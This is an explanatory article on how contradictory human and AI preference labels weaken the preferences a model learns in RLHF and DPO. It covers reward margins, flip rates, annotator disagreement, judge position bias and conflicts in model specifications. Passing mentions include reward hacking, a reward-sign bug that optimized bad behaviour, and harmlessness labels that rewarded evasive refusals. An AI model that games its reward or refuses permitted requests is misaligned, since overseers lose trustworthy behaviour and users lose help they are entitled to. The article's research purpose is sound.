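# Contradictory supervision and the weakening of learned preferences in alignment training

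## What does a preference label teach a model, and what makes labels contradictory?

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but no settled way of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large model at this stage receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and a deadline in a law on internet gambling. Alignment training turns such a model into an assistant that behaves as people want, and part of that training relies on preference labels. A preference label is a judgement, by a person or an AI, that one of two answers to the same prompt is better.

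Developers use comparisons because they cannot write a rule that captures what they want, and because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. But people disagree and make mistakes, and AI judges are inconsistent in different ways. Any large collection of labels therefore includes contradictory ones, which favour opposite answers on the same pair or opposite principles on similar pairs.

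### From a choice to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these stages to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give any answer a single score. OpenAI then trained the fine-tuned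 model, now called the policy, to produce answers with high scores.

The last stage used no human labels. The reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments, so any distortion in what the model had learned from those judgments could pass to the policy.

Labellers often rate a pair of responses on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert notes that developers who collected the eight-step version still reduced it to a binary signal before training the reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the drawback of pairwise data is that it may hide how intense a preference is. A single binary label records which response the labeller preferred, but not by how much. The strength of the preference has to come from how often labels agree, together with an assumption that converts those frequencies into distances between scores.

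### The reward margin

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers, and call their difference, m = r(A) − r(B), the reward margin. Then

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 means an even chance. A margin of 1 means a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A, a margin of 2 means 88%, and a margin of −1 means 27%. In the other direction, the margin is the logarithm of the odds: log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Only the difference counts, since adding ten to both scores changes no probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

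Training adjusts the reward model to lower the logistic loss, −log σ(m), where m is now the margin in favour of whichever answer the labeller chose. If the model already scores A above B by 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. The slope of the loss matters more than its value, because the slope determines how strongly each label changes the model's preference. When A leads by m, a label for A raises the lead with strength 1 − σ(m), and a label for B lowers it with strength σ(m).

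Suppose that 100 people judge one pair and 73 of them choose A. At a margin of 0, every label pushes with a force of 0.5, so the majority makes the margin grow. As it grows, the labels for A push less and the labels for B push more. The margin stops growing at 1, where 73 labels with a force of 0.27 each balance 27 labels with a force of 0.73 each. If all 100 people had chosen A, nothing in the loss would have opposed them, and the margin would have kept growing until training stopped. Some disagreement is therefore useful to the method, because dissenting labels keep the margin finite and their share determines its size.

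In practice, a pair often has only one label, and the network pools evidence across similar pairs. This pooling also assumes that a single reward function lies behind everybody's choices. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption. A split of 73 to 27 gives a fitted margin of 1, but it can arise either because every labeller wavers between A and B or because 73 people firmly want A and 27 firmly want B.

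### What β does, and training without a reward model

When the policy trains against the reward model, it does not simply maximize the score. Its objective is

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. β fixes how strongly training holds the policy near that starting model. The penalty has two purposes: it keeps the policy among the sorts of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, spell out the extremes. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, and as β grows without limit, the best policy is the starting model unchanged.

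Between the extremes, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(m/β). With a margin m of 1, that factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.5, and 22,000 when β is 0.1. Both the sign and the size of the margin therefore affect behaviour.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to solve for the reward. The result, called the implicit reward, is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the trained model's probability of giving an answer divided by the starting model's. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared.) Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts the difference between two implicit rewards into the same logistic loss and trains the policy directly on the labels, so contradictory labels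 act on the policy's own probabilities without a reward model in between. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The implicit margin is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference for A of only 53%, so a further label for A still pushes the policy almost as hard as at the start.

### Labels from an AI

An AI can replace the human labeller. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this for judgements about harm. For each comparison, the researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible answers marked (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing between them, drawn at random from a set of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities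 the model assigned to "A" and "B" as its next token became the label. The researchers produced 182,831 AI labels this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

A label of this kind can vary in strength, because 0.8 is a different target from 1. Bai and colleagues found that such soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the choice. However, when they had the model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. They then clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which improved the results. A target of 60% fits a margin of only about 0.4, so they were deliberately weakening the labels.

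Cost explains much of the appeal of AI labels. Lambert puts one human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Human errors scatter, while an AI judge tends to repeat the same errors.

### The flip rate

Researchers who study bad labels usually summarize them with the flip rate, ε, which is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is the same for every comparison, is below one half, and is known to whoever trains the model, though they admit that in practice it has to be tuned on held-out data. Experimenters also create flips deliberately. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swap the chosen and rejected answers in an existing dataset with a fixed probability.

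At a flip rate of one half, labels contain no information about which answer is better. Above one half, the model learns the reverse preference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an accident close to flipping every label. In a section titled "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior", it describes a coding bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

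The flip rate is easy to confuse with the rate of disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two people who independently judge a pair with a margin of 1, without any error, will disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), even though the flip rate is zero. Estimating ε from a count of disagreements therefore requires an assumption about the margins. The definition of the flip rate also assumes that there is a label that should have been recorded, which is doubtful for some contradictions.

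### Five ways for labels to contradict each other

The simplest case is a labeller's mistake. Lambert's book includes a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Suppose one poem follows that instruction, the other does not, and a tired labeller clicks on the wrong one. The labeller would correct the label on a second look, so it is a flip in the full sense.

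People also change their minds about which answer they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested for this with participants who compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of them returned after three days to judge the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons. They were more likely to repeat a choice they had first marked as "much" better (34 of 46) than one they had marked as "slightly" better (17 of 29). The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with many of the reversals coming from near-ties, where neither judgement need be a mistake.

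Two labellers with different tastes can contradict each other even when each is consistent. For example, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it, while the other acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single practice run. Some labellers prefer the blunt answer and others prefer the warm one, but an assistant that knew who was asking could satisfy both groups.

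Opposed values are harder to accommodate. When a user asks how lock-picking works, one labeller may prefer the full explanation because adults are entitled to information, while another may prefer a refusal because a few of the people who ask will be burglars. They disagree about what the assistant should tell everyone, so tailoring answers to each user would not resolve the disagreement, and neither would reading the question more carefully.

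A single developer can also produce contradictory labels by changing its instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness while training InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. At Anthropic, early instructions asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, which Bai and colleagues think produced many labels in favour of evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Later instructions, which Anthropic used only for testing, told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection when both were equally harmless. Labels collected under the old and new instructions would conflict if pooled, even if every worker had followed the instructions correctly.

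The remaining contradiction is specific to AI judges and arises when a verdict depends on the order of the answers. A judge may choose the blunt answer when it comes first, but the warm one when the order is reversed. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, call this a position flip. They ran four small open-weight models as judges on 100 pairs. Repeating a pair in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that all three models it tested were inconsistent when the order was reversed. Asking a person again will often reveal a slip, but the four judges' inconsistency appeared only when the answers were swapped, and checking for it this way doubles the number of judgements.

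A typical training record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but doesn't show which of these causes led to the choice. A misclick against A and a principled objection to A lower the margin by the same amount. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal. Judging the consequences of that choice requires knowing whether a preference keeps its direction after training on such labels, and how much of its strength remains.

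## How often do human and AI labels contradict each other, and why?

Many preference datasets give one label per pair even when several people judged it. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had released only the combined ones. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and called one answer slightly or significantly better, or called them tied. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

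A pair of answers counts as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides thought the answer they preferred was significantly better.

These figures differ from the chance that two annotators disagree, because one dissenter among four is enough for a response pair to count as divergent. If nobody declares a tie, two annotators chosen at random disagree half the time on pairs that split three to one, and two thirds of the time on pairs that split two to two. A divergence rate of 39% would then mean that two random annotators disagree on between 20% and 26% of pairs, plus any disagreements between slight preferences, which the definition of divergence excludes.

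Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Their version penalizes opposite strong preferences more than slight differences. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low. The public release of HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs because its creators dropped those with high disagreement, so it shows less disagreement than the annotators' original labels did.

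### What people disagree about

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then categorized 50 new pairs from each dataset. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs, and they add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
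|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | Whether there is a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
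| Safety | Whether the content is too risky | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or say it is impossible | 4% | 4% |

Disagreements most often come from matters such as length, complexity and unclear prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement therefore reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. In a typical case, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either. Disputes over whether an assistant should answer at all, like the one about lock-picking, are rare in both datasets.

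However, none of the table's ten categories covers annotators' own mistakes. The "errors" row concerns mistakes in the answers, which one annotator may notice and another miss. The researchers also inferred causes from the text of the answers without asking the annotators, so two answers of very different length will look like a dispute about length even if an annotator clicked the wrong one. Their evidence shows that most diverging pairs give people a good reason to differ, but it can't show how many of the dissenting labels the annotators would stand by. The researchers' judgements of cause also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

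### From disagreement to error

If every pair did have one correct label, the rate of disagreement would reveal the rate of error. Suppose that two annotators each get the label wrong at rate e, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

d = 2e(1 − e)

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A disagreement rate of 27% then implies an error rate of about 16%. This is slightly more than half of 27% because both annotators are wrong, and so agree, on 2.6% of pairs.

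The same 27% disagreement rate can arise without any errors if 84% of people sincerely prefer one answer in each pair and 16% prefer the other. In that case, e is the share of labels that go against the majority. Counting disagreements can also miss mistakes, since two annotators who believe the same confidently stated falsehood will agree.

Published estimates of "noise" in preference data tend to combine human and AI labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) estimates that 20 to 40% of labels are noisy, based on figures from earlier papers. It defines a noisy label as one that disagrees with a reference, such as a domain expert's choice. The noise rate was 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. It was 15 to about 41% for AI labellers across five datasets and 21 to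 37% for reward models across four.

The reference labels used to measure a judge's "noise rate" are usually somebody's judgements too. If 16% of them go against the majority, a judge that always picks the majority's answer would have a noise rate of 16%. A judge that picks the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, independently of the reference, would have a noise rate of 0.10 × 0.84 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 23%. This is more than twice its real error rate and within the range that Gao and colleagues report.

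One of their simulated labellers follows the Bradley-Terry model, and they count every choice of the lower-scoring answer as noise. On a pair with a margin of 1, 27% of the labels are therefore noisy, even though the flip rate is zero under the definition used so far.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise without any second opinion. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when it conflicts with the predictions of a statistical model, and divided the number of flagged samples by the total. The results vary enormously:

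| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flag means that a label is hard to predict, which can be due to a mistake, an unusual preference or a weak predictor. The 48% figure for SHP (the Stanford Human Preferences dataset) cannot be an ordinary flip rate. If 48% of its labels were randomly reversed, no model could match more than about 52% of fresh labels from the same source, yet Gao and colleagues list a reward model that matched about 74%. The figure may be so high partly because Pan and colleagues score one answer at a time. An answer that lost its comparison can still be good, and its text contains no information about the answer it lost to. At the low end, HelpSteer's 3.6% is surprising because annotators disagreed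 on 24% of pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2. Neither figure is much use as a value of ε unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

### When an AI judge favours a position

One source of error in AI judges is position bias. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on a share s of pairs, regardless of content, and picks the better answer on the rest. If the developer randomizes the order, the better answer comes second in half of the first group, and the judge labels those pairs wrongly. This gives a flip rate of s/2 over the whole dataset. If s is 20%, one label in ten favours the worse answer.

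The same assumptions imply two quantities that researchers can measure without knowing which answer is better. The first answer wins a share s + (1 − s)/2 of comparisons, and its excess over one half, s/2, equals the flip rate that the bias causes. Swapping the answers reverses the choice on a share s of pairs, which is twice that flip rate.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the excess for 21 judges on MT-Bench, presenting each pair in both orders. The excess ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Among the newest models in the study, which ended in April 2026, the excess was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. In terms of the worked case, position decides 38% of Qwen's verdicts and causes a flip rate of 19%, while for GPT-5.4 the figures are about 17% and 8%.

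Order can affect verdicts even when the excess is low, because a judge may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. These tendencies cancel in the average but still produce wrong labels, and swapping the answers detects both. When Shaik and colleagues did this with their four small judges, between 32% and 50% of verdicts changed on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, and between 17% and 38% changed on 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench. Halving these figures gives flip rates of 16% to 25% for JudgeBench and roughly 9% to 19% for MT-Bench.

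Their data also provide a check on the worked case's assumptions. On JudgeBench pairs where the verdict changed, the judges' original choice was correct 47 to 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Where the verdict held, they were correct only 60 to 69% of the time, while the worked case assumes 100%. With s at 40% and an error rate of 35% on the remaining pairs, 41% of all labels would be wrong, about half of them because of position.

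Position bias is also equivalent to a flip rate only if the answer order is random. If a developer always lists the newer model's answer first and uses a judge that favours the first answer, the labels will favour the newer model on every position-driven pair. RewardBench, a common test for judges and reward models, originally put the correct answer first every time, so Norman and colleagues had to randomize the order before using it. Even with random order, the errors are not spread evenly. They fall on the position-driven pairs, where the labels contain no information, so the noise is instance-dependent, with an average rate of s/2.

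The bias would be difficult to correct with a fixed adjustment because its direction varies. In a swap test on SummEval, a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that 83% of GPT-4o-mini's order-biased verdicts favoured the second answer, as did 87% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 mixed tasks. Scoring answers one at a time does not avoid the problem. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges a list of possible scores with a description of each. Some judges favoured the first score on the list and others the last, and reordering the list changed which answer came top on 15 to 41% of prompts.

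The size of the position bias also depends on how it is measured. One shortcut is to compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the judge's first token, without generating the rest of its reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tried this on 924 pairs for which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 89.7% of the choices, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply first. The shortcut overstated position bias in every condition they tested, though it usually changed accuracy by less than a point.

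### Other inconsistencies in AI judges

Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most position-biased judges in the study, yet each gave almost the same verdicts when asked again (test-retest reliability above 0.95). This is possible because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

Some judges do vary between runs, however. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge each of the 29 tasks 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The median rate per task was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% on eight tasks. The answer order also varied randomly between runs, so these figures include some position bias. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the tasks.

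Setting the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero reduces this variation but may not remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges running on a commercial platform still changed some verdicts at temperature zero with a fixed model version. The judges that Shaik and colleagues ran on their own hardware never changed a verdict under these settings. One plausible reason for the difference is that commercial providers process many requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic.

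In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. The judges' verdicts matched the human label 58% of the time on average, and 63% after averaging over both orders of the responses. On MT-Bench, this averaging raised agreement from 63% to 70%, while two people agree with each other about 65% of the time. By the formula above, and ignoring ties, a judge that always sided with the human majority could match at most about 77% of individual human labels, so some of the remaining mismatch on MT-Bench comes from disagreement among people.

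Averaging over both answer orders did not help everywhere. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is deliberately the one that looks better on the surface, it lowered agreement from 48% to 46%, because position bias had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers. A model trained on the judges' labels for pairs like these would learn the reverse preference, and an average flip rate of 20% over a whole dataset could hide that.

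Judges can also contradict themselves across three answers. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no pair has opposite labels, but no set of scores fits all three choices, because the first two require A to score higher than C and the third requires the reverse. If each choice has the same number of labels, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so every margin is zero.

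Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such non-transitive choices by comparing answers from three models at a time, averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of presentation. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of instructions produced one, depending on the three models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21 to 23% did. Both judges are old, and the large gap between them suggests that stronger judges do better. GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive choices were most common when the three models were close in quality. Position bias explains some of them, but they also occurred on instructions where all of its preferences stayed the same after the answers were swapped. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. For instance, it might choose A over B for accuracy and B over C for brevity.

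Forcing a choice may contribute to all of these inconsistencies by hiding indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when asked which of two values matters more, and the models did so between 48% and 100% of the time. But adding a tie option increased both position bias and cycles in the experiments by Xu, Ruis and colleagues.

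### Contradictions in the written principles

A judge that applies each principle faithfully can still produce contradictory labels if the principles conflict. When a developer picks a principle at random for each comparison, as Anthropic did, two nearly identical pairs can receive opposite labels because one is judged by a principle that favours a full explanation and the other by one that favours caution.

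Developers have since written much longer documents, called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for conflicts in these documents by generating hard cases. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that put the two values in conflict, plus two variants in which the user favours one value. In one example, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete results, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

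Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers used this scale to score all twelve answers. They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and taking the larger one. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

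Three AI evaluators read OpenAI's entire Model Spec and decided by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five models give clearly different answers and none complies, there may be no compliant answer. In one such case, a request for risky information might have come from a legitimate researcher, so refusing violated the principle "assume best intentions", but answering violated the safety rules.

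The 9.7% figure depends heavily on the evaluators, and rises to 49.4% if an objection from any one of the three counts as a failure. Any two evaluators agreed on only 68 to 77% of answers (overall kappa 0.42), even though all three were capable models reading the same document. For example, one answer outlined a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 labelled it compliant because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different readings of the principles, not from oversight.

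Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is indirect evidence about a document. The models may differ in training or ability, and outsiders do not know which version of the specification each one learned from. If all the models happen to resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing them will not reveal it.

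The researchers therefore audited the text itself, using the Model Spec of 18 August 2026. They split it into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority, because the document already states which rule takes precedence when authority differs. Claude Opus 5 then looked for conflicts within each group. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. Five passes yielded 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. When the researchers dropped these requirements, the model reported 221 candidates, of which only three proved to be real conflicts.

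In one of the five conflicts, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that will go straight into another program. One rule requires the assistant to follow the instruction without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another conflict, a user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. Under the document, the assistant should not impose a point of view on creative work, but should also state clearly that fundamental human rights violations are wrong. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions.

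Five confirmed conflicts among 405 rules is a small number, though the method may have missed others and did not measure how often real requests run into them. Still, so few strict contradictions could hardly explain why evaluators disagree on a quarter or more of answers. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different versions of the document and the first deliberately sought out hard cases, but it suggests that ambiguous wording produces more contradictory AI labels than rules that cannot both hold. A clearer definition or an extra example could reduce disagreement over ambiguous wording. In the translation case, however, two judges could each follow the document faithfully and give opposite labels, and rechecking their work would reveal no mistake.

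## How do contradictory labels shrink a learned preference?

If a model is trained on enough labels for a pair of answers, or for pairs it treats as alike, the margin it learns depends only on how often each answer wins, regardless of why judges disagree. The effect of a given flip rate on that margin can therefore be calculated.

### From a flip rate to a fitted margin

Take a pair with a true margin of m, so that a labeller who makes no errors prefers A with probability σ(m), and let each label flip with probability ε. A recorded label favours A in two cases. Either the labeller preferred A and the label did not flip, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(m), or the labeller preferred B and the label flipped, which has probability ε(1 − σ(m)). Their sum is the observed preference rate:

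q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)

The reward margin is the logarithm of the odds, so a model trained on these labels settles at

fitted margin = log(q / (1 − q))

With a true margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, the share of labels for A falls from 73% to 64%, and the margin falls from 1 to 0.57. Other flip rates give the following:

| Flip rate (ε) | Fitted margin when m = 1 | Fitted margin when m = 3 | Upper limit for any m |
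|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 2.28 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

As long as ε is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as σ(m), so the model's preference weakens but keeps its direction.

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the log-odds of the same observed rate differ from those of clean labels. A fit to flipped labels is therefore biased as well as imprecise, so they propose a corrected loss.

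The formula also applies when no labeller makes a mistake. Suppose that 80% of labellers have a margin of 1 in favour of A, 20% have a margin of 1 in favour of B, and all of them report their preferences correctly. The share of labels for A is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, which is again 64%. A reward model trained on these labels learns a margin of 0.57 in favour of A, which matches none of the labellers' own margins.

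### Why strong preferences lose the most

The table shows that a flip rate of 0.2 removes 43% of a margin of 1 but 59% of a margin of 3. The reason is easier to see in the lead, which is the share of labels for A minus the share for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of m gives a lead of tanh(m/2). *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses this form to show that flips act linearly on the lead, so a flip rate of ε multiplies every lead by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 0.2, a lead of 46 percentage points (m = 1) becomes 28, and a lead of 91 points (m = 3) becomes 54.

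The difference comes from converting the lead back into a margin. Near an even split, the two are almost proportional. A lead of 10 points corresponds to a margin of 0.20, and a lead of 20 points to 0.41, so small margins shrink by about the same factor as the lead, 1 − 2ε. Near unanimity, a few points of lead make a much larger difference to the margin. A lead of 90 points corresponds to a margin of 2.9, and a lead of 99 points to 5.3, so flips that remove those last few points also remove much of the margin.

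Flips also limit the margin. Even if every labeller prefers A, a share ε of the labels will favour B, so the fitted margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). At a flip rate of 1%, this limit is 4.6.

As a result, large margins end up close together. At a flip rate of 0.2, true margins of 3 and 6 become 1.22 and 1.38. Without flipped labels, a labeller would choose the worse answer about 5% of the time for the first pair and 0.2% for the second, but the reward model learns almost the same margin for both.

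### Flips compared with hesitation

Not all noise has this limit. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish mislabelled data, in which each label flips with a fixed probability, from uncertain data, in which labellers see the difference between two answers less clearly. They model uncertain data by dividing every true margin by a constant before drawing the labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does the same and calls the constant a temperature. A temperature of 2 halves every margin, so a simulated labeller who was right 90% of the time is now right 75% of the time.

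A flip rate of about 0.19 would also turn 90% into 75%, so the two kinds of noise have the same effect on that pair. They differ on a pair with twice the true margin (4.4 instead of 2.2). The temperature halves that margin too, to 2.2, while the flips reduce it to 1.4. Hesitation therefore preserves the relative strength of preferences, while flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. Misclicks probably resemble flips, since a labeller can hit the wrong button on an easy pair as well as a hard one, but tiredness could cause either kind of noise.

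Ordinary Bradley-Terry variation at a temperature of 1 does not shrink the fitted margin. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which this variation made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from those a noiseless labeller would have given. Treating that 33.6% as a flip rate and correcting for it would inflate the margins.

### How opposing labels cancel during training

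Contradictory labels start to weaken the preference at the first update, before the margin reaches the fitted value given by the formula. At that update, every label pushes on the margin with the same force of 0.5. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, the 27 that favour B cancel 27 of them, and the remaining 46 push the margin up with a total force of 23. With a flip rate ε of 0.2, the split is about 64 to 36 and the total force is about 14. Flipping multiplies the average first step by exactly 1 − 2ε, for large margins as well as small ones.

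The same cancellation happens in DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that every pair starts with an implicit margin of zero and every label with a weight of one half, because the policy begins as a copy of the starting model. The first step follows the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping the two answers reverses the direction of this step without changing its size.

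Im and Li extend this analysis to a family of losses that includes DPO. At the start of training, only the slope of the loss at a margin of zero matters, and that slope is the same for every label. They analyze a finite number of steps because developers usually stop fine-tuning well before the loss reaches its minimum. In a run that stops very early, all margins shrink by a factor of roughly 1 − 2ε, and the upper limit in the table has little effect.

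Later in training, the average push on a pair with current margin r is q − σ(r), which falls to zero when r reaches the fitted margin. At that point, on the pair with a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 0.2, each dissenting label pushes more than three times as hard as each majority label.

In a small example from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a model learns a linear reward from five comparisons between numbered items. Four labels correctly mark the higher number as preferred in the pairs 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, while the fifth wrongly marks 2 as preferred to 4. Under the logistic loss, the correct labels raise the model's weight, but a single update from the wrong label reverses much of that increase.

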